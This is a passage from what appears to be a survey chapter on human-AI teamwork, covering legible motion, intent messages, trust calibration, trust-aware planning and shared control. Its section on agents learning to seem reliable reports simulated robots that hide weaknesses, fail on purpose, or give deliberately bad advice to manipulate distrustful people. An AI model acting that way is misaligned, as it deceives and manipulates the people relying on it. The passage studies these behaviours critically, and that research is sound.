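If the hand rises at a steady speed, these four readings give a legibility of about 0.61 for the straight path and 0.68 for the bent one. But the bent path's predictability is only 60% of the straight path's. A newcomer watching the bent path can tell sooner which cup the robot is reaching for, while someone who already knew would wonder why the hand swerved.

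Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, report an online test of this conflict with 432 people. They watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a person reaching for one of two objects. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal. The legible paths averaged 6.75 on a score that combined speed and accuracy, and the predictable ones averaged 5.73 (p = .019). Other participants, who already knew the goal, rated how well each path matched their expectations. They rated the predictable paths higher for the dot and the person, but not for HERB.

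The researchers then asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach, and got five different answers. One thought its large hand would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. The formulas depend on what observers consider efficient, and people watching an unfamiliar machine or a newly trained agent may disagree about that.

Exaggeration also helps only up to a point. In a second experiment, with 297 usable responses, moderately curved paths revealed the dot's goal sooner than a straight one, but stronger curves brought no further improvement. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of the movement. Those who saw the most extreme curve were less confident about the goal than those who saw a moderate one, and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither object. The method in Dragan and Srinivasa's *Generating Legible Motion*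 (2013) therefore maximises legibility only among paths whose cost stays below a limit.

### Adding legibility to the reward

A robot that plans its whole path in advance cannot respond when a person steps in front of it. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), in which a robot infers its user's goal and helps to reach it, instead scores each action separately. The score compares how likely the action would be under the inferred goal $g^*$ and under the most easily confused alternative:

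$$\ell(s,a)=\log\frac{\pi_H(a\mid s,g^*)}{\max_{g\neq g^*}\pi_H(a\mid s,g)}$$

Here $\pi_H$ is a model of how a person with a given goal would act. A positive score means the action is more probable under the inferred goal than under any other. For an agent that pursues a goal of its own, that goal can serve as $g^*$. In reinforcement learning, a designer can then add the score to the task reward, with a weight $\lambda$:

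$$\tilde R(s_t,a_t)=R(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,\ell(s_t,a_t)$$

Suppose the onions are up and to the left of the agent, so that either move is equally good, and the plates are directly to the left. Lin's model of a fairly reliable person, from the previous section, gives these probabilities:

| Move | Going for onions | Going for plates | Legibility score for "onions" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.475 | 0.025 | 2.94 |
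| Left | 0.475 | 0.925 | −0.67 |

An agent trained with the bonus learns to go up first. Both routes to the onions are the same length, so taking the clearer one doesn't delay the agent.

The clearer route is often longer. A pair that delivers a soup every 40 steps makes ten in a 400-step game. Two extra steps per soup would reduce that to about 9.5, a loss of about 10 points. The detour is worthwhile only if it saves the pair more than two steps of collisions and hesitation per soup. This benefit may not appear when training in simulation, because a simulated partner that does not infer goals from movement gains nothing from the clearer route.

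The bonus can also lead the agent to pace back and forth instead of doing its task. Once the agent is level with the onions, stepping left scores 0.67, because left is the only good move toward the onions but one of two good moves toward the plates. Stepping back to the right scores 0, because that move is equally unlikely for either goal. An agent with a large $\lambda$ could therefore repeat these two steps indefinitely and collect 0.67 points of legibility each time. Averaging the score over the whole walk, as Dragan's formula does, reduces this incentive. Requiring a minimum task score would limit how much task performance the agent gives up for legibility.

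One argument for legible motion is that it makes people feel safer and more comfortable. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) lists earlier studies that found this. But Dragan and Srinivasa's participants only watched videos, so their results don't show whether a partner who is busy cooking would notice a slight swerve.

### Announcing the current subtask

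An agent can also announce its intentions in words or symbols. The announcement may report a *commitment*, which binds the agent for a while, or only the agent's current choice.

One source is a hierarchical policy, which divides each decision between two networks:

$$z_t\sim\pi_{\text{high}}(z\mid o_t),\qquad a_t\sim\pi_{\text{low}}(a\mid o_t,z_t)$$

The upper network chooses a subtask from the current observation, such as "place onion in pot", and the lower network chooses the button press that carries it out. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) turned these subtasks into messages for people playing Overcooked. Each message was accurate when sent, because the subtask determines the agent's next action. But the upper network chose again at every step, ten times a second. Saying "I'm going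 to place onion in pot" takes about two seconds, during which the network makes some 20 new choices, so the message describes only the subtask chosen when it was sent.

In a pilot with eight graduate students, a message at every step was too much to follow. The final system sent one only when:

- the person was in or near the agent's path,
- the subtask was essential to finishing a soup,
- the agent had walked a set distance since its last message, or
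- the agent had switched to a new subtask.

It also left at least six seconds between messages.

The experiment had 38 participants, most of them experienced gamers. The agent was silent for 14 of them, showed its messages as text at the bottom of the screen for another 14, and spoke them through a speech program for the other 10. Each participant played four 80-second games in Counter Circuit. Players with the silent agent averaged 125 points and the others averaged 114, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .136).

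Scores rose by 9.3 points per game with messages and by 4.6 without (p = .087). Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that messages may help people adapt to the agent. However, if the averages cover all four games, players with messages would have started about 18 points behind and finished about 4 behind, so they may just have been catching up. The study was too small to detect moderate effects, so it does not rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

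The clearest result came from a questionnaire that scored players' bond with the agent from 1 to 7. The average was 4.65 with the silent agent, 4.26 with text and 3.23 with speech (p = .003). Fernandes and Sardinha argue that a spoken intention sounds like a promise, and this agent often didn't do what it had announced. One player who got text messages wrote that the agent "kept saying it was going to do A and then did B ...".

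That explanation is plausible but untested, because all three groups played with the same policy, which was free to switch subtasks. The computer voice varied in quality between browsers and may have annoyed people. Text may have done less harm only because several players overlooked it. A better test would compare two speaking agents, one that finishes each subtask it announces and one that can switch.

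Committing to a subtask also has a drawback, because the agent will keep carrying an onion to the pot even if the person fills it first. One compromise is to let the agent drop a subtask that has become pointless, as long as it announces the change. Under Klein's Basic Compact, partners are likewise expected to say when they cannot do their part.

### Forecasting the agent from outside

Many trained policies have no subtasks to show. In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) left the agent unchanged and trained a second network to predict the agent's next three actions from the last ten steps of play. The network's training data came from games the agent played with a copy of itself and with other agents of varying skill. When the agent played with people, arrows on the kitchen floor showed its predicted moves.

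The arrows are a forecast that the agent does not have to follow. But the predictor learns from what the agent went on to do, so it can anticipate a change of plan that the agent's current subtask would not reveal. The forecast covers only three actions, or 0.6 seconds at five steps a second.

The experiment divided 87 people into three groups, who saw the trained predictor's arrows, random arrows or none. Each person played two 80-second games in each of five kitchens, one with a self-play agent and one with a fictitious co-play agent. The trained predictor significantly raised team rewards in four of the kitchens. Random arrows didn't help, so the benefit came from the information in the predictions and not from having something extra on the screen. People who saw the trained predictor's arrows also said they could anticipate their partner better.

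The arrows made no significant difference in the fifth kitchen, where one player naturally fills the pots while the other serves, so their paths rarely cross.

The predictions helped even though they were often wrong. With human players, the predictor got 60% to 87% of actions right, depending on the kitchen and agent, and it was usually less accurate than with simulated partners. At 60% per action, all three arrows would be right about 22% of the time if errors were independent. Errors probably cluster, which would make the true figure higher.

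### Messages the agent learns to carry out

Training can also tie an agent's behaviour to its messages. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games*, did this in *Honor of Kings*, a multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA) game between two teams of five. Human players of the game already send each other signals by dragging icons onto a map. Gao and colleagues put signals from people and agents into one format:

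$$m=\langle L,\,E,\,T\rangle$$

$L$ is one of 144 squares on the map, $E$ is what to do there, such as killing a dragon, and $T$ is a time limit. They set the limit to 20 seconds because people completed about 80% of such plans in that time. Training has three stages:

1. One network learns from human players' signals to propose a message that suits the situation.
2. A second network learns by self-play to carry out messages.
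3. A third network learns to select the most valuable message for each agent from all those that people and agents have sent.

In stage 2, the agent receives an extra reward for moving closer to the square in the message:

$$r^{\text{int}}_t=\lvert x_t-L\rvert-\lvert x_{t+1}-L\rvert$$

where $x_t$ is its position. It also receives the game's usual rewards, so that it learns to follow messages without losing more often.

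Selecting a message commits an agent to it only until the next round of communication. The messages agents send are just proposals, so an agent may propose one plan and then select a teammate's. When an agent selects a person's message, it goes to the requested place but replaces the requested event with the one its own network favours there. An agent that selects "Come and kill the dragon" is therefore committed to coming, but not to attacking the dragon.

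Gao and colleagues report that their agents work reasonably well with people of different skill levels. A 20-second commitment suits a large battlefield but would take up a quarter of an 80-second Overcooked game.

### Content, timing and channel

The designer must also decide what to communicate, when, and how. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for these choices, based on earlier research rather than a new experiment.

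A message can convey the agent's current state, its reasoning or its future actions. People can often work out what comes next from the current state alone when they know the task, but they need the reasoning or the plan when the task is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues recommend fuller messages while the team is planning and brief ones once it is acting. They also advise against mixing an immediate move and a long-term goal in the same signal.

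Visual signals can point to an exact place but compete for attention with everything else on the screen. One player in Fernandes and Sardinha's text group did not notice the messages until the last game. People can notice sound when their eyes are busy, but it can irritate them, and noise can drown it out. Vibration is discreet but cannot convey much.

The time available limits how an agent can show its plan. A collision warning has to arrive before the person chooses a path, which in a small kitchen may leave only a second or two. An arrow can show a turn at once, but a spoken description of it might not finish before the collision.

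One way to decide when to communicate is to treat a message as an action with a cost. Seo, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *From Assumptions to Actions*, score every possible action, including sending a message, as

$$U=\mathcal{L}\cdot\mathcal{G}-\lambda\,\mathcal{C}$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the probability of the situation in which the action would be useful, $\mathcal{G}$ is how much it would then help, and $\mathcal{C}$ is its cost. For example, suppose a message about the agent's route would be worth 0.8 if the person were about to take the same route, and the weighted cost of sending it is 0.1. If the chance of that conflict is 30%, the score is 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.14. If the chance is 10%, the score is −0.02, so the agent does better to stay silent.

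Seo and colleagues tested this approach with 12 people doing household tasks in a simulated home. The agent was a language-model planner, with no reinforcement learning. Each person worked with three versions of it:

| When the agent sent messages | Average steps to finish |
|---|---|
| When the score favoured it | 72.42 |
| Never | 75.67 |
| Before every physical action | 114.25 |

Constant messages slowed the work down, largely because the experiment's rules made each message use up time in which the agent could have acted. The slowdown is therefore weaker evidence of how much the messages distracted people. The selective version beat the silent one by only about three steps, too small a difference to mean much with 12 participants.

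The versions differed more clearly in people's ratings. People found the selective agent more trustworthy than the silent one, and more useful and efficient than the one that sent messages constantly. In interviews, they complained that constant messages interrupted their work and that silence left them unsure what the agent was doing. Messages in this task could also give the locations of hidden objects, so the benefits did not come only from announcing intentions.

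### Does explaining more improve teamwork?

The argument that it does has five premises:

1. The team does worse than it could because the person does not know what the agent will do.
2. More explanation supplies that knowledge.
3. The person can absorb it without neglecting the task.
4. It is still accurate when the person acts on it.
5. The person can use it to coordinate better.

Whether the first premise holds depends on the task. It holds in kitchens where the agent could take several routes, but holds much less in Wang's fifth kitchen, where the division of labour was obvious. It may also stop being true as people learn the agent's habits.

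The second and third premises conflict, because a fuller explanation takes longer to absorb. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2021) tested how different amounts of information affected people working with an agent in the building game Minecraft. According to Fernandes and Sardinha's summary, novices did better with short messages about the agent's status, but not with a diagram of its full decision tree. Experts did worse when they received explanations. The diagram contained far more information about the policy than the messages did, so these results are direct evidence against the idea that more information is better.

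Everyone in the study had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours, and the researchers divided them into novices and experts by performance, so the "novices" were not beginners. The agent followed hand-written rules and acted as an assistant that gathered and built things, so the results may not carry over to a trained agent that does half the work.

Military planning tasks provide stronger support for fuller explanations. Barnes and colleagues describe three sets of experiments, on defending a perimeter, supporting infantry and routing a convoy. People made better decisions about when to accept the agent's advice when it disclosed more of its reasoning and uncertainty. But each trial was a separate decision about a frozen situation, so people had time to read. Players in a real-time cooking game have less time because the soup keeps cooking while they read.

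The fourth premise fails when an agent announces choices it may revise a tenth of a second later. A longer explanation makes this worse because more can change before it ends.

The fifth premise holds in Wang's experiment, where people could use the arrows to step out of the agent's way. It is weaker when the person wants a different plan. One of Fernandes and Sardinha's players said that hearing the agent's next action was not enough to coordinate, because players could not tell it to do something else.

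People may still like explanations that do not help them. Participants in Paleja's experiments rated agents that explained themselves more highly whether or not performance improved, so approval is poor evidence that the team works better. (Whether explanations lead people to trust an agent too much is a separate question.)

The evidence better supports the narrower claim that brief, reasonably accurate signals about the agent's next moves help when the partners might get in each other's way. The agent could give its reasons between games, when the person has time to read them and the agent's next choice cannot make them out of date.

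## Trust that matches what the agent can do

People can approve of an agent without working any better with it. Their approval matters less than whether they leave the agent the tasks it does well and do the rest themselves.

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that researchers still draw on, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behavior, such as leaving the pots to the agent. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. Someone may trust the agent but do the job themselves because handing it over takes too long, or distrust it but hand the job over because they are busy.

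Liking and preference also differ from trust. A person likes an agent when they find it pleasant to work with, and prefers it when they choose it over another. They can prefer one agent to another without trusting either.

*Misuse* is relying on a machine for a job it can't do. In Lee and See's example, the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. *Disuse* is rejecting a machine that could do the job, as some paper mill operators did with automated controllers.

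### Calibration and resolution

*Calibration* is how closely a person's trust matches what the agent can do. *Resolution* is how finely that trust distinguishes between levels of ability. The distinction matters most when an agent is reliable in only one kind of situation.

Suppose an agent carries soup without trouble on 95% of its trips across open floor, but on only 55% of its trips through a narrow corridor. It makes equal numbers of both. Three players have different expectations:

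| | Open floor | Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's actual success rate | 95% | 55% |
| Ana expects | 75% | 75% |
| Ben expects | 80% | 40% |
| Cleo expects | 95% | 55% |

Ana is right on average, but her trust has no resolution, so she expects too much of the agent in the corridor and too little elsewhere. Ben tells the two situations apart but underestimates the agent in both. Cleo's trust is well calibrated and has good resolution.

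Suppose each player would succeed on 70% of trips in either place, and leaves a trip to the agent whenever they expect it to do better. Ana leaves every trip to the agent, and 75% succeed. Ben and Cleo both take over in the corridor, and 82.5% succeed. Ben's pessimism doesn't lower his success rate, because he still makes the right choice each time.

If the players could manage 85% themselves, Ben would stop using the agent, and only Cleo would benefit from it. Reliance depends on people's confidence in themselves as well as in the agent. Lee and See describe a comparison in which students were more confident in themselves than pilots were, and less willing to hand tasks to automation.

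Good resolution is hard to achieve with a trained network because people can easily see a corridor but may have no visible sign that a situation was missing from the agent's training.

### Is the higher-scoring agent the better teammate?

Researchers often choose between agents by their scores. Treating the winner as the best partner for people involves several assumptions:

1. The score measures what the team wants to achieve.
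2. An agent that scores well with other programs will score well with people.
3. People can tell which partner is helping them score.
4. They will trust and prefer that partner, and so keep working with it.

Two experiments tested these assumptions with the card game Hanabi, in which the score measures success because points are the only goal. Siu, Peña and colleagues ran the larger experiment four years after their group ran the smaller one, and reported it in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025).

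In the 2021 experiment, 29 people each played three games with Other-Play, the agent trained with scrambled labels to discourage private codes, and three with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules. They did not know which was which. The two agents' scores with people did not differ detectably (p = .71), although Other-Play worked much better with unfamiliar programs, averaging 16.4 points to SmartBot's 10.4 in the group's later tests with unrelated agents.

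People were also poor at judging who was helping. Their ratings of the team's performance rose only weakly with the score, and their ratings of the agent's play did not rise with it at all. When they compared the two partners directly, they preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, and thought it was the better Hanabi player.

Three people each reached 24 of the 25 possible points in a game with Other-Play. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. Yet all three expressed the strongest preference for SmartBot that the scale allowed.

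Experienced players rated Other-Play especially low, while novices rated the two agents about the same. Some players gave up on cooperating after Other-Play ignored their hints. Preference therefore matters even to a designer who cares only about the score, because a person who has given up contributes less. But preference was again not the same as trust, since people's ratings of each agent's trustworthiness after individual games did not differ significantly.

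In the 2025 experiment, 241 participants each played four games with each of two agents drawn from a set of eight. They rated each agent on six statements about qualities such as teamwork, trust and predictability. Siu and colleagues had already measured how the agents behaved in games without people, and they checked which of those measures predicted the combined rating. The table shows the correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. RandomBot, which plays random legal moves, behaves so unusually that including it changes many of the correlations.

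| Measure | All agents | Without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| Score with people | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Score with agents trained separately by the same method | not available | 0.23 |
| Score with unrelated agents | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Diversity of actions | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| How strongly each move depends on the partner's last one | 0.52 | 0.33 |
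| How often it discards a card known to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |

Discarding a card that is known to be playable is a *dominated* move, meaning that a better one is available whatever the partner does.

Siu and colleagues are only partly right that an agent's score with people predicts its ratings less well than many measures taken without people. Diversity of actions is a better predictor than that score only when RandomBot is excluded, and dominated discards are better only when it is included. Scores with agents trained the same way predict ratings slightly better than scores with people, but they exist for only five of the agents. Scores with unrelated agents do not predict ratings when RandomBot is excluded.

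All the relationships are also weak. When RandomBot is excluded, the score with people accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings, and the best measure accounts for about 11%. Each measure of behaviour has only one value per agent, so these comparisons are based on at most seven agents, however many people took part.

There is more direct evidence that obvious blunders annoy people. Participants could press a button when their partner's last move seemed questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, that card was known to be unplayable. In games without people, such plays made up at most about 1% of the agents' turns.

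Learned agents did better in the 2025 results. Some of the highest ratings went to agents trained by off-belief learning, a method that discourages them from reading private meanings into a partner's moves. Other-Play and SmartBot were rated about equally. The 2021 participants were mostly experienced players, which may explain their harsher ratings.

A very low score is a good reason to reject an agent, since people rated RandomBot worst. But among competent agents, the score is a poor predictor of which one people will want to work with.

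### What a card game leaves out

Hanabi is useful for studying how people react to an agent's moves, because players can't talk and have little else to judge the agent by. But players can examine each move for as long as they like, and they can't take over the agent's turn or leave it to work unattended. The experiments therefore measured attitudes and preferences much more than reliance.

People working with an agent in real time may not watch it closely enough. Lee and See review experiments in which people with several tasks missed failures in highly reliable automation, while people whose only task was to monitor it caught nearly all of them. Hanabi players resemble the second group, so studies of the game can show why attentive people reject a capable partner, but not whether busy people will trust a poor one too much.

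In a flight simulator, giving people back the monitoring job for ten minutes made them much better at detecting failures after the automation resumed.

The findings about particular behaviours may not apply to other tasks either. Siu and colleagues point out that people may like varied actions in Hanabi but want a repetitive partner on a production line. People probably dislike obvious mistakes across a wider range of tasks, although someone busy cooking may not notice them.

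### Showing the states that matter most

Nobody can check what a trained policy does in every situation. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed showing people only the situations where the choice of action matters most. They define the set of critical states as

$$\mathcal{C}_\pi=\left\{s:\ \max_a Q(s,a)-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_a Q(s,a)>t\right\}$$

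$Q(s,a)$ is the same kind of reward estimate as in Q-learning, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, and $t$ is a threshold. The formula compares the best action's value with the average value. On an empty road, a car might value steering left, straight and right at 49, 50 and 48, a gap of 1. With a stopped car ahead, the values might be 50, −40 and −40, a gap of 60, which makes this state critical.

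Another definition picks out the states where the policy strongly favours a few actions. This works only if the policy chooses almost evenly among actions in other states, so Huang and colleagues trained theirs with Soft Actor-Critic, which encourages an agent to act as randomly as it can without losing much reward.

The display came from running the policy for 10,000 time steps, sorting the most critical 10% of states into ten groups and picking the most critical state from each. A person who sees a wrong action in the display can decline to use the agent, and one who notices that a hazard is missing can prepare to take over when that hazard appears.

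A test of the display involved 60 people and two policies for highway driving. The better policy crashed once every 700 steps and the weaker one once every 640, but the weaker one also failed in some simple traffic. One group saw critical states, another saw randomly chosen states, and a third watched a minute of driving. All three groups then looked at further situations and said how likely they would be to take control.

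Only the people who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the weaker policy (p = .001). They also reported more trust in the better policy, but this difference was not significant. They answered questions about still pictures, so the experiment did not test whether they would react in time.

Seeing critical states also made people less inclined to take control from either policy, including the weaker one. That could be dangerous if the display looks reassuring but omits a hazard. The agent's estimates determine which states count as critical, so the display won't show a hazard the agent has not learned about. The person has to notice that it is missing. In an earlier test with 72 people and the video game Pong, showing a wrong action sharply reduced trust, but leaving out a critical state did not significantly reduce it.

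### Stating confidence

An agent can also say how likely it is to succeed, which would help a player like Ana tell the corridor from the open floor. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Implementation of Human-AI Interaction in Reinforcement Learning* that people are more likely to trust an agent that signals its confidence or justifies its advice. But more trust helps only if the agent deserves it, and their review gives no figures for how well confidence signals match people's trust to what the agent can do.

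In older experiments covered by Lee and See's review, people gave more weight to reliable sources of information when the brightness of a display showed how reliable each source was. The review also describes pilots who knew that a tool for predicting other aircraft's paths was imperfect, and who divided their attention better between its predictions and the raw data as a result.

This works only if the stated confidence is accurate, so that about 80% of the actions an agent gives an 80% chance of success do succeed. A policy's action probabilities do not measure the chance of success. A chef may step left with probability 0.99 because the other moves are worse, even though stepping left will probably end in a collision. The designer needs a separate estimate of success, checked in games with people. Estimates from self-play would probably be too high, because a copy of the agent is an unusually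 easy partner.

A constant display of percentages would also distract people from the task. Xiao and colleagues describe a method by Okamura and Yamada that avoids this by monitoring how much a person relies on the system and giving an alert or explanation only when that reliance seems too high or too low.

### Planning with trust as a hidden variable

An agent can also account for trust when deciding what to do. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), a robot arm had to clear three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or take the object themselves.

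The robot can't observe trust, so it keeps a belief about it, just as an agent can keep a belief about its partner's goal. The model is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. Here the hidden part is trust, $\theta$, on a scale from 1 to 7. It changes after each event $e$, such as a success with a bottle:

$$\theta_{t+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(m_e\theta_t+c_e,\ \sigma_e)$$

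This is a bell curve whose centre depends on the previous level of trust and on what happened. A second formula gives the probability that the person leaves the robot alone:

$$P=S\big(b\,r_{\text{success}}+(1-b)\,r_{\text{failure}}\big),\qquad S(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $b$ is how likely the person thinks the robot is to succeed, which rises with trust. A success with a bottle is worth 1 point and a failure 0, because the bottles don't break. For the glass, the values are 3 and −9. If the person steps in, the team gets 0. The formula then gives these probabilities:

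| Person's estimate of success | Leaves the bottle to the robot | Leaves the glass to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 5% |
| 75% | 68% | 50% |
| 90% | 71% | 86% |

A person who doubts the robot will probably let it move a bottle but not the glass. The planning program therefore starts with the bottles, builds trust and leaves the glass until last.

Chen and colleagues fitted the model to data from 222 people and compared their trust-aware robot with one that ignored trust and started with the glass. Among 201 people who watched videos online, the trust-aware robot earned more points (p = .006), and people stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. In a test with a real robot and 20 people, the trust-aware robot again earned more points (p = .004). Nobody stepped in for the can, and people stepped in 71% less often for the glass.

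The robot always succeeded in these trials, so more trust was always better. A fixed rule of moving the safest objects first would have produced much the same order, so the trials show that the order matters, but not that the robot needed to estimate anyone's trust.

Estimating a person's trust matters more when the robot has a weakness. In a simulation, Chen and colleagues gave the robot a 90% chance of dropping the glass and allowed it to fail on purpose. It reached for the can first to see whether the person would step in. If they did not, it inferred that they trusted it too much and deliberately failed with the bottles. It then reached for the glass, which the person was now likely to take themselves. This policy averaged −1.36 points, against −1.65 for one that maximised trust (p < .001).

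Chen's robot could not speak, so it failed on purpose as a warning. An agent that can communicate should instead say that it is likely to drop the glass.

*Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) uses a similar model. A person's trust affects whether they take over from the robot, and that trust changes with how well the robot handles incidents.

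### Trust after an error

Errors lower trust, and they tend to count for more than successes. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, use a simple model that captures this. It keeps a running total of good experience, $\alpha$, and bad experience, $\beta$, and expects trust to be

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both start at 1, each success adds 1 to $\alpha$, and each failure adds 3 to $\beta$. After five successes, trust is 6/7, or 0.86. One failure reduces it to 6/10, or 0.60, and the agent then needs 18 successes in a row to get back to 0.86. If the failure comes after 50 successes instead, trust falls only from 0.98 to 0.93.

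Chen and colleagues found that the more people trusted the robot, the more trust they lost when it failed. The two results are compatible because the robot handled only five objects and nobody had much experience with it. High trust based on a short record may be particularly fragile.

The kind of error also affects trust. In experiments that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large but constant one, and people kept using faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. This supports the design principle of putting consistency before accuracy. A fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in similar but independent controllers. An agent that fails in the corridor might therefore keep a player's trust elsewhere, if the player can see that the corridor caused the failure.

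Distrust can also persist after a system improves, because people who have stopped using it don't see the improvement. One way to repair trust is to give the agent low-risk jobs, like Chen's bottles, where people will let it try again. Telling people what went wrong and where it could happen again should also help, since it makes the fault more predictable. None of these experiments tested whether an apology or an explanation restores trust.

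### Learning to seem reliable

An agent rewarded for being trusted may learn to seem reliable without becoming so, because trust is easier to raise than ability. Lee and See report that people trust web pages more when they have cool colours and balanced layouts, and that pilots were more likely to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. An agent could also gain trust by hiding its failures.

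In Chen's simulation, for example, the policy that maximised trust had the robot reach for the fragile glass first. Nobody had programmed the robot to hide its weakness, but this order had that effect, partly because people were most likely to step in while their trust was low, and so would not see the robot drop the glass.

Designers can instead reward only the task and treat trust as a means to it, as with Chen's better policy, but Guo and colleagues found that this can also lead to manipulation. In their simulation, a robot scans buildings for threats and advises a person whether to put on heavy protective gear. If the robot assumes that distrustful people do the opposite of what it says, it gives them bad advice on purpose. The evidence Guo and colleagues cite for such contrary behaviour comes from dealings between people, so it is unclear how often people treat robots this way.

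To fix this, they add a bonus for actions that increase trust and shrink the bonus as the mission goes on. *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) adds a limit on how much task reward the robot may give up for trust, which also countered the manipulation in simulation. *ToP-ToM* (2023) applies reinforcement learning to the same problem and reports a better balance between trust and team performance than a fixed trust reward gives.

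A trust bonus is safe in Guo's simulation because trust there rises only when the robot's advice proves correct, but real people's trust can also rise for worse reasons.

A better reply is to reward the agent when people's beliefs about it are accurate. Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, give a robot extra reward for the overlap between its true chances of success and failure, $p_i$, and the chances the person assigns to them, $q_i$:

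$$\sum_i\min(p_i,q_i)$$

Suppose the robot succeeds 80% of the time. If the person believes this, the overlap is 1. If they think it succeeds half the time, the overlap is 0.7, and if they think it never fails, the overlap is 0.8. The robot loses reward whether people overrate or underrate it, so it has an incentive to reveal what it can't do.

In their experiment, a person and a robot collected items on a shopping list that only the person could see. The robot couldn't pick up small sweets, and it could show this by hovering over them. Twenty-eight people took part, and the analysis excluded four. Over the last three of five rounds, people working with this robot earned more than those working with a standard planner (p = .002), and at the end they trusted it more (p = .037). Their beliefs about what it could do also became more accurate. However, unlike the standard planner, this robot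 also learned what the person could pick up, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the extra reward.

The method also requires the robot's success rates and an estimate of what the person believes. In the experiment, the researchers supplied the success rates, but a learned agent would have to measure them with people. The method assumes that people update their beliefs rationally, giving successes and failures equal weight. People who give failures extra weight may trust the robot much less after an error than the method estimates.

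## Sharing control of the same action

In *shared autonomy*, human input and agent output jointly determine each action. This lies between trusting an agent with the whole task and doing the task alone. For example, a person pushes a wheelchair's joystick, the agent works out its own heading, and the chair moves in a direction that depends on both.

This differs from three other ways of working together:

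- Dividing tasks: the two chefs in Overcooked share a kitchen, but each player moves only one chef.
- Giving advice: the agent recommends something, and the person then acts alone.
- Taking turns at the controls: one party controls the whole machine until the other takes over.

Researchers often use the term more loosely. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) also applies it to systems that automate selected parts of a task, and *Flip Co-op* (2025) also applies it to takeovers. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) points out that taking turns is mathematically a special case of mixing commands in which only one party's command counts at a time.

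### Averaging two commands

The simplest way to mix commands is *linear blending*, a weighted average. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, writes it as

$$u=K_hu_h+K_Ru_R,\qquad K_h+K_R=1$$

Here $u_h$ is the person's command, $u_R$ is the agent's, and $K_h$ and $K_R$ are their weights. The designer can fix the weights or let them vary, for instance with the agent's confidence about where the person wants to go. The controller in *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) sets both to 0.5.

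Averaging can turn two safe commands into a dangerous one. Suppose a wheelchair is approaching a pillar 4 metres ahead and, allowing for the chair's width, any heading within 8.6 degrees of straight ahead will hit it. If the person steers 20 degrees left and the agent steers 20 degrees right, either command alone would avoid the pillar, but their average would send the chair straight into it.

| Person's weight | Blended heading | Result |
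|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 20° left | Clears the pillar |
| 0.8 | 12° left | Clears the pillar |
| 0.7 | 8° left | Hits it |
| 0.5 | Straight ahead | Hits it |
| 0.3 | 8° right | Hits it |
| 0.0 | 20° right | Clears the pillar |

Varying the weights doesn't remove the problem. If control shifts smoothly from the person to the agent, the heading sweeps across the pillar. The person may notice and steer harder to the left, but if the agent corrects just as hard to the right, the average stays the same.

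The blend fails because the agent chooses its command without considering the person's. Passing on the left was also safe, but the agent proposed only the path it ranked highest. Trautman proposes scoring the possible paths on safety, efficiency and agreement with the person together, which would favour the gap on the left. He proves that linear blending is the special case in which the agent's options form a single bell curve around one best choice. A pillar with a gap on each side gives two peaks, and the average falls between them, where the pillar is.

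*Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) warns that it can be very hard to predict when a blend will fail this badly. Blending is still one of the most widely used methods, according to *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026). Blending is simple, and this problem does not arise in open space, where every heading between two safe ones is also safe.

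### Choosing the nearest good action

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the average with a choice. Earlier methods usually needed a model of how the machine moves, a list of possible goals or a model of how the person behaves. Theirs could do without all three, because the agent treats the person's input as one more observation:

$$\tilde s_t=(s_t,a^h_t)$$

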